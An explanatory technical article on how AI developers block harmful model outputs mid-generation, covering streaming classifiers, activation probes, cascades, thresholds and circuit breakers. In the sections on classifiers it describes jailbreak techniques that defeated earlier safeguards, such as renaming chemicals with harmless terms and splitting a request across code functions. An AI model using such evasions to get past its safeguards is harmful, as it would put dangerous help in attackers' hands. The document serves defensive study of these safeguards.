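# Blocking harmful AI outputs during generation, and what recovery after a block requires

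## What it means to block an output during generation

Blocking during generation is a family of safety techniques for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These techniques monitor the text, or the computation behind it, while the model is still producing its answer. They cut the answer off or divert it when it starts to become harmful, for example by turning into instructions for a weapon. AI developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people who set out to defeat that training often succeed, and blocking during generation gives the developer another chance to prevent harm. The same techniques apply to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account, though the thing to block may then be an action rather than a sentence.

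A block interrupts a response or task in progress. The user may have had a legitimate purpose, and an agent may have finished only three of five steps. Recovery ranges from ending safely to completing the legitimate part of the task. It depends on what the mechanism stopped and when, which in turn depends on how language models generate text.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is a product of $n$ separate steps:

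$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the prompt and on all of the answer so far. Once a standard model has generated a token, it cannot take it back, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*.

A language model computes its output from its input using long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a new list for each token. These lists carry information about more than the next word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet, its activations represented possible rhymes before it started the second line. When researchers suppressed the concept "rabbit", the model ended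 the line with "habit" instead. The system ordinarily discards activations after using them once, but a small added classifier can read them with very little extra computation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

At every step of generation, the partial answer and the model's activations can be inspected before the user sees the next token. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each token as soon as it is generated. If a check waits for the complete answer, the operator must either show the user any harmful text and then withdraw it, or make every user wait until the check is over, as *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes.

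Another reason to act partway through is that an answer that starts badly tends to continue badly, because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer, and forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of that answer. As the forced opening grew longer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. Starting with a refusal had the opposite effect. A version of Meta's Llama 2 without safety training answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

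Qi and colleagues attribute both results to safety training mainly affecting the start of an answer. On harmful answers, the token probabilities of safety-trained models differed greatly from those of their counterparts without safety training over the first few tokens, and much less after that. One likely cause is that the people who write training examples almost never write an answer that begins harmfully and then refuses. Training by reward doesn't correct this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

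These 2024 tests used small models, but the pattern has persisted. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found the same rise with longer harmful openings, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that openings of 100 to 200 tokens were enough to get past the safety training of Claude models. The Anthropic researchers who studied the couplet saw something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a trick led the model to start writing dangerous instructions, features that promote grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and the model refused only after finishing it.

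### What counts as a block

A block happens when a safety mechanism stops or disrupts an output or action. Three other things produce similar results and are easy to confuse with a block.

A model's own refusal is not a block. When a chatbot writes "I can't help with that", the model has generated those words token by token, without interruption. Product documentation blurs this distinction. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, the company's service returns the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier cuts off a stream, but returns standard text when the model itself declines. A developer who counts responses labeled "refusal" is therefore counting blocks. The label also arrives in a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

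Unlike blocking during generation, input screening judges only the prompt, and rejects it or lets it through before any output exists. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the prompt predicts the outcome by giving 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious in their source datasets, but only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) led any model to a harmful answer, and just 18 did so for all seven. Rejecting every prompt labeled malicious would mostly have stopped exchanges that were going to end safely. The gap is partly due to the labels, since in two of the four source datasets "malicious" means that the prompt tries to hijack the model with planted instructions, not that it asks for something harmful. Still, whether an answer is harmful clearly depends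 on the model as well as the prompt.

The early part of an answer already contains much of the information a classifier needs. When Mishra and colleagues showed classifiers only the first 30% of each answer, the classifiers reached roughly 85–95% of the accuracy score they achieved with the whole answer. The researchers did not run a complete system that stops answers on this basis, so the result doesn't measure how much harm such a system would prevent.

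Safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer in advance, which Zhang and colleagues call prevention. If a harmful answer begins anyway, the training triggers no separate step, and the model keeps choosing tokens as before.

Circuit breakers are hard to classify under this definition because they are added through training but act during generation. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) install them by further training the model's weights, with no second program running alongside. Their main method is representation rerouting. When the trained model begins a harmful output, its activations shift away from the values they would otherwise have taken, and the output breaks down. One could object that this, like all training, only changes token probabilities.

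A circuit breaker counts as a block here because of when it acts, regardless of how the developer installed it. Zou and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model modified with circuit breakers the opening of a harmful answer. From the tenth layer onward, its activations departed sharply from those of the original model while it was still processing that opening. With one prompt to another model, the change came only after generation had started. These measurements suggest that a circuit breaker's action is an event that an observer can detect, time and link to a particular output. The researchers propose using a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to detect the change and tell the user that generation has stopped.

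### The four parts of a blocking mechanism

Four questions describe any of these mechanisms: what it reads, what rule triggers it, what it does, and what state it leaves behind.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a one-page handout that teaches office staff about phishing emails. The request looks harmless, and an input screen lets it through. The first paragraph of the answer explains what phishing is, and the second lists warning signs. The third offers a realistic example, but then gives a ready-to-send message impersonating a real bank and directions for setting up a fake login page.

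An operator can use a classifier that reads the request together with the answer so far, because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a classifier of this type, gives the example of "Sure, here is the recipe". Other mechanisms read only the answer, or the model's activations.

*What triggers a block.* The classifier gives each new token a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be harmful. In the phishing example, the score might stay near 0.02 for most of the first two paragraphs, jump briefly to 0.6 at a phrase about stealing passwords, and then climb past 0.9 in the third. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest rule, which stops the stream once any token's score exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this rule would cut off the handout at the harmless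 phrase in the second paragraph. Requiring a long run of high scores would avoid that, but would miss any harmful answer of only a few words. *HaloGuard 2.0* blocks an answer when either one token has a very high score or two tokens have somewhat lower scores.

Blocking mechanisms differ in what they do to the output. In the phishing example, the classifier halts the stream mid-sentence. Circuit breakers disrupt the output, and the backtracking method of Zhang and colleagues discards it. In backtracking, the model produces a special marker, the software deletes everything before the marker, and the model writes a new answer. In the phishing example, that would delete the two good paragraphs along with the bad one. A service can also hand the request to another model, an option that Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes for developers. If an agent were about to send the email itself,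 a monitor could deny that one action and give the agent a reason.

The block leaves the user with two useful paragraphs, a fragment of the third, and no finished handout. The fragment may already contain some harmful text, since the score takes a few tokens to rise. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first tokens until a check has passed, which would briefly delay the output, but a buffer at the start would do little about harm that begins in the third paragraph. Faults in the surrounding software can make the leak worse. During tests of an early classifier system, Sharma and colleagues found that an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

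The conversation history is also part of this state. If the fragment stays in the history, the model generates its next answer from text that already contains a harmful opening. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the block, or to clear the history, and warns that otherwise the blocks will continue. For an agent, the state includes any file changes it has made and messages it has sent, and halting the model does not undo them.

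### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Its effectiveness is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it gets the model to answer. Developers of blocking mechanisms try to lower that rate, which is trivial if nothing else matters, because a system that blocks everything has a rate of zero.

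The missing half is the false positive, a harmless output or action that the mechanism blocks. The opposite error is a miss, or false negative, where harmful output gets through. A threshold sets the balance between them. The reason is that the scores of harmless and harmful answers overlap. A careful handout on phishing uses many of the same words as a phishing kit, and a harmful answer in disguised language may score low. Imagine three harmless answers whose highest scores are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.65, and three harmful ones that peak at 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95:

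| Block when the score exceeds | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

No threshold gets all six right. Only a better classifier, one that pulls the two groups of scores apart, reduces both errors at once.

Li and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real data. They varied how many tokens their monitor had to flag as harmful before it stopped an answer. At the strict end, the monitor caught about 99% of harmful answers, but about 16% of the answers it stopped were harmless. At the lenient end, it caught 91% of harmful answers, and about 2% of the answers it stopped were harmless. They suggest that a filter for children should sit near the strict end, while one for a customer-service bot can miss more harmful answers.

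Those percentages make the monitor look somewhat better than it would in most settings, because about 44% of the answers in their dataset are harmful. Harmful answers are usually much rarer, so most of the errors would be harmless answers wrongly stopped. Mishra and colleagues found a proportion in their corpus equivalent to roughly 37 harmful answers in 1,000. With the same error rates, the strict setting would catch nearly all 37 and wrongly stop around 140 harmless answers, while the lenient one would catch about 34 and wrongly stop around 14.

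Some providers let customers choose the blocking threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists settings for its Gemini models that block content rated low and above, medium and above, or only high, and one that turns automatic blocking off. Researchers can also choose a threshold based on the false positive rate they are willing to accept. Zou and colleagues did this to compare circuit breakers with probes that halt generation. On 500 harmless requests from real users, the original Llama 3 model declined 2.2% and the version with circuit breakers failed to answer 6.2%. They then set the probes' threshold to give about the same rate as the circuit-breaker version before testing either method against attacks. Commercial services need much lower rates. Anthropic reports that its newer classifier system blocked 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

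## Classifiers that watch the text and the model's activations

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most thoroughly documented blocking systems. The company introduced them in January 2025 and rebuilt them a year later. The original system has one classifier for the prompt and one for the answer. The 2026 version reads both together and also uses the activations of the model it guards. Most of the changes between the two versions addressed a specific security or cost problem.

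### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues started from a list of rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. Their published example, on chemical weapons, forbids topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. It also lists what the classifier should allow, including high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals.

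The researchers used language models to turn this list into training data. A model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm wrote requests on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals. To prepare the classifiers for disguised requests, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreaks to them. They also added harmless text from outside contractors. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new data instead of collecting it by hand.

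Adding training data generated from the list of permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%, even though the comparison classifier had also trained on a pool of ordinary harmless text. This is probably because a classifier that has seen few harmless chemistry lessons tends to give them high harm scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to let the lessons through, which also lets through more weapons instructions.

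The input classifier reads the complete prompt. The output classifier has a harder task, because it must give a score after every token, before the answer is finished. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict, from the tokens so far, whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

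Here $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$, grows as the estimate moves away from the label. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ penalizes the classifier for getting worse at ordinary next-token prediction, which helps prevent it from fitting its training examples too closely. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$.

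During training, the researchers gradually replaced $p_t$ with the highest estimate up to that point. This matches the stopping rule, because one high score ends an answer even if later scores would be low. They made the change gradually because, once it is complete, only the highest-scoring token in each answer contributes to learning, which can make training unstable.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the researchers expanded the permitted list, recalibrated the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

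A streaming classifier can also correctly stop an answer, but only after the model has produced harmful information. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 of the model's answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. A language model acting as judge classified 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, as already containing harmful information.

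### Why the answer alone is not enough

A classifier that sees only the answer can't decode terms that the prompt has redefined. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who told the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless terms such as "food flavorings", so that the answer read like a recipe.

Sharma and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code. Attackers got around this defense by splitting the request into pieces. In one example, the attacker scatters the words of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, then asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it in a disguised format. The input classifier receives what looks like an ordinary program, and the output classifier receives odd but apparently harmless text.

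Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. Under two attacks that combined splitting with disguised output, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. The researchers don't consider this much protection, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

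Their solution is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. The software stores the earlier computation, so the classifier doesn't have to process the prompt again for each batch. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this job without special training. In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the older pair of classifiers.

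The drawback was that the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the two older classifiers combined. It is larger than the old output classifier, which was a small model, and it has to read the whole exchange.

### Running the expensive classifier less often

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a fairly crude classifier can identify these. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a cascade of two classifiers. The first uses less compute and screens every exchange, and the second runs only on the exchanges that the first flags. OpenAI uses a similar cascade, in which a fast classifier first checks whether the content is about biology.

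The saving is easy to calculate. Let the expensive classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. If the cheap one costs $c$ units and passes on a fraction $p$ of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is:

$$c + p = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43$$

With approximate values from Anthropic's system, the first classifier uses about 333 units of compute to check 1,000 exchanges. The second, which needs more compute per exchange, uses 100 units to check 100 of them. The total is about 433 units, compared with 1,000 if the second classifier checked every exchange. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of the total.

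The first classifier can have a low threshold because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the second classifier for another check. But if the first classifier misses a harmful exchange, the second won't check it. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks they had collected from earlier tests.

The complete cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software. Those two changes alone cut the compute used by the more compute-intensive classifier by a factor of three. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 expected from the rounded figures above.

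By the same formula, passing on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would only lower compute use from 0.43 to 0.38. A first classifier that used almost no compute would lower it to 0.10.

### How a linear probe works

A probe comes close to costing nothing because the guarded model has already computed the activations that it reads. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

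$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. Training sets only the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The sum $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95, and −3 becomes 0.05. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of the model into one list, and found that using fewer layers made the probe worse.

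Training a probe to work on partial answers is difficult because each training exchange has a single label. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, but then one explains how to make a nerve agent and the other discusses fume hoods. Every token in the first answer is labeled "harmful", and every token in the second is labeled "harmless". Standard training would push the probe's output toward 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though that paragraph is harmless.

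The researchers made two changes. They first averaged the logits over a sliding window of the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose that 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one alarming token has a logit of 9. Without averaging, that token gets a probability of 0.9999 and ends the answer. The average of all 16 logits is −2.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1. In the tests, a 16-token window worked better than shorter or longer ones.

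The researchers also changed how much each token counts in training. In the softmax-weighted loss, tokens with high average logits get most of the weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A very large $\tau$ makes all tokens count the same, and a very small one puts all the weight on the highest logit. Anthropic used $\tau = 1$. The effect is easier to see with three invented points in an answer:

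| | Safety introduction | First mention of an ingredient | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit | −4 | −2 | 3 |
| Probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Weight | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Penalty if the label is "harmful" | 4.02 | 2.13 | 0.05 |
| Penalty if the label is "harmless" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 3.05 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are correct: low for the harmless opening and high for the instructions. Equal weights would still give a loss of 2.06, mostly because of the opening. Softmax weights reduce the loss to 0.07, so training barely changes these predictions. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and softmax weights raise the loss from 1.06 to 3.03. This asymmetry suits streaming, where a single false alarm blocks the rest of the response.

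In operation, the system replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, $s_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)s_{t-1}$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight of older tokens fades. The software then stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16.

### Why probes are cheap, and what they add

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much computation a probe requires for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that reads all 46 layers, with 4,096 activations in each, uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

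The researchers then trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people. They set every classifier's threshold to block 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time. It did better than the cascade classifier that uses less compute and almost as well as the one that uses more. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Because the attacks were a fixed set from the past, the test is weak evidence of how the probe would do against people who know about it and try to fool it.

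The best results came from averaging the logits of the probe and the more compute-intensive text classifier. This combination did much better than either one alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, seemingly because text classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. When the attack exchanges were ranked by how harmful they looked, the text classifiers' rankings agreed more with each other than with the probe's. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same data they used for testing, which usually makes results look better than they are. That probably mattered little here, since equal weights came close to the best result.

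The 2026 production system puts these pieces together. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges combines both:

$$z_{\mathrm{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}}$$

### Cost and flag rates in use

The 0.05% rate mentioned earlier comes from running this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It was a shadow deployment, which normally means the classifiers score real queries without affecting the answers. Out of every million queries, the probe passed on about 55,000 (5.5%) for further checking, and the system flagged 500.

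The cascade formula explains most of the saving. If the probe is practically free, the cost is the 5.5% that reaches the text classifier, or 0.055 units. That is about one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, and one-eighth is also what Cunningham and colleagues measured. They compared four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 system:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production queries flagged |
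|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute that Anthropic reports is the drop from 150 to 3.5, measured from the most expensive design in the table. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the 2025 design still added around 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add about 1%.

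The new system flags 0.05% of queries, about a third fewer than the older design, which flagged 0.073% when the same team rebuilt it and ran it on production traffic. The new system flags slightly more than the two designs in between. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper, a sevenfold difference, but that older figure represents only 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations and comes from classifiers trained on a different constitution. Anthropic's clearer achievement is keeping the flag rate low while making the system harder to defeat and able to run on far less compute.

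### Most flags can still be mistaken

A flag rate of 0.05% means that very few users ever encounter a block. Some of those users may not have been asking for anything harmful. The share who were depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, which Anthropic has not published for this system.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 out of every million queries are harmful, and that the system catches 95 of them. It flags 500 queries in total, so the other 405 flags, or 81%, are mistakes. The result changes a great deal with the assumed number of harmful queries:

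| Harmful queries per million (invented) | Caught at 95% | Mistaken flags out of 500 | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 481 | 96% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 81% |
| 400 | 380 | 120 | 24% |

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of queries is harmful, the system catches a fraction $d$ of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of flags that are correct is:

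$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harm is rare, $\pi$ is tiny, and even a very small $f$ can make most flags wrong. In the middle row of the table, $f$ is about 0.04%. For half of the flags to be correct, Anthropic would have to cut $f$ to less than a quarter of that without missing any more harmful queries.

The mistakes also affect some users far more than others. Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two exams. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad test of general and academic knowledge, but 26% of the much harder ones from GPQA. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from real users, they blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered. A chemist could be blocked regularly while most other users never are. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, which suggests that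 the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

### The safety margin

Developers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

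The margin gives the classifier room for error, including errors that an attacker causes. If dangerous requests score 0.7 or more and a jailbreak can lower any score by 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 will let some dangerous requests through. With a threshold of 0.4, the jailbreak only unblocks requests that would have scored between 0.4 and 0.5, which were probably harmless. But the lower threshold also blocks everyone else's requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7.

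Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories to show where the margin lies. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits, which both legitimate security professionals and attackers do. The margin mainly covers "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding software flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them. Benign work, such as debugging, is meant to get through, but some of it falls within the margin by mistake.

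Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that the technique had only reached into the margin, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

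The margin was even wider in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one independent evaluation that triggered the safeguards, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic trained a better classifier instead of raising the threshold, which would have shrunk this margin quickly but let more harmful requests through. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, the updated system diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model. The new classifier still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same request could come from a drug developer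 or someone building a weapon.

### Other streaming guards and how fast they react

Other developers have released streaming classifiers that anyone can download, and some have measured how quickly these react. In October 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3Guard, which includes a version that scores each token as it arrives. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a different solution to the problem of having one label for a whole answer. The team tried to find the exact token where each harmful answer in its training data turns harmful.

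To do this, they cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline, that token became a candidate for the start of the harm. This test alone would often pick a token too early, because models can drift from a harmless beginning into harmful content, so another model checked whether the text up to the candidate was already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm. To avoid blocking an answer over a single stray score, the finished classifier flags it only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or borderline.

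Human annotators then marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. The classifier was slower on 569 samples that also included the model's reasoning, the rough working that some models write before they answer. It detected the harm in those samples within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. The authors attribute the slower detection to the informal, unstructured style of reasoning text. On average, the streaming version was only about two points less accurate than a version that reads the complete answer.

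Qwen3Guard runs as a separate model, while *PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, reads the guarded model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. It learns how much attention to give each layer at each token, and its more accurate versions keep a running memory of the answer so far. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it added between 0.8% and 2.3% to the total response time. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their length. This figure isn't directly comparable with Qwen3Guard's 86%, because it excludes the unsafe answers PGuard missed and doesn't measure whether the harm had already started by then.

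PGuard flagged between 2.3% and 2.8% of answers in ordinary harmless conversations, around 50 times Anthropic's rate of 0.05% for all queries. Much of the difference is probably because PGuard covers 29 categories of harm, while Anthropic's classifiers cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which rarely come up in ordinary conversation. A developer who wants to block many kinds of harm will probably have a higher flag rate than Anthropic's.

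Researchers disagree about how often a streaming guard should make a decision. After the words "mix the bleach with", the next word could be "water" or the name of another cleaner, and a classifier cannot determine which from the text so far. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that this missing context makes streaming guards block harmless text on sensitive subjects and makes them easier to jailbreak. *SentGuard* (2026) found that verdicts on single tokens were unstable and caused frequent false positives, so it checks each complete sentence before releasing it.

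*ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token before releasing it and deals with the instability by accumulating evidence across tokens. Like Anthropic's probe, it learns from one label per answer, but it uses those labels to work out step by step where the harm begins. *NExT-Guard* (2026) also needs no token-level labels, but in PGuard's own comparison it was much less accurate on answers than PGuard running on the same model. *Kelp* (2025) points to a problem with the test material and introduces a new benchmark built from answers that models had produced in real time.

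Qwen3Guard's results suggest that a guard that makes a decision at every token can usually identify the harmful sentence. Waiting until a sentence ends before showing it delays the output slightly, but the user never sees a harmful sentence that the guard catches.

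## Circuit breakers that disrupt the model's internal representations

A circuit breaker changes the model itself so that its answer becomes incoherent as it turns harmful, whereas classifiers and probes stop the output of an unchanged model. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in June 2024 because attackers can phrase the same request in so many ways. An attacker can ask for bomb-making instructions through role-play, in another language, or with a string of odd characters found by computer search, and a developer who trains the model against each trick will always be reacting to new ones. But whatever the prompt, the model must compute the instructions before it can write them, and the activations that produce them should look much the same each time. If training disrupts those activations, the developer doesn't have to foresee the prompt.

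The length of an answer also helps the defender. An attacker has to keep the model producing the harmful answer to the end, which may take hundreds of tokens, and the model can break down at any token. Ordinary safety training mainly protects the first few tokens.

The argument assumes that a new jailbreak will produce harmful text through activations similar to those in the training data. Only testing can show whether this is true. The assumption held up well in the original experiments but less well against some later attacks.

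### Two sets of training text

The method needs examples of what to disrupt, called the circuit-breaker set, and examples of what to preserve, called the retain set. To build the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and harmful answers in many categories, then removed examples that closely resembled the test questions. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

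Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, which complicated the training. If a training example includes the request, the activations partly reflect a prompt that the model would normally refuse. Training on those activations could damage the model's refusals and leave out the activations that occur after a jailbreak gets past them. The researchers therefore deleted the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers. Adding these examples cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

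Llama 3's retain set also included examples of refusals, so that the model would keep refusing in plain language when it could. Without those examples, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but the model became worse at ordinary conversation.

### A training step

Training uses two versions of the model. One is a frozen copy of the original, which provides the activations the model had before training. The other has low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the existing ones, and only these adapters change during training. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

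At each step, both versions process the same harmful text and the same harmless text. Let $h_s$ be the frozen model's activations on the harmful text and $h_s'$ those of the model in training, with $h_r$ and $h_r'$ the equivalents for harmless text. The method computes two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_s \cdot h_s'}{\|h_s\|\,\|h_s'\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \|h_r - h_r'\|_2$$

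The fraction in the rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the straight-line (L2) distance between the old and new activations.

Two-dimensional vectors show how the losses differ. Suppose the original activation is (1, 0):

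| New activation | Relation to the original | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Parallel, twice as long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (−1, 0) | Opposite | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The rerouting loss depends only on a harmful activation's direction, so doubling the activation's length doesn't reduce it. Rotating the activation away from its original direction reduces the loss until the two are at a right angle. Beyond that point the loss stays at zero, so it doesn't push the activation any further. An orthogonal activation has no component in the original direction, whereas an opposite one would still carry the original information with its sign reversed.

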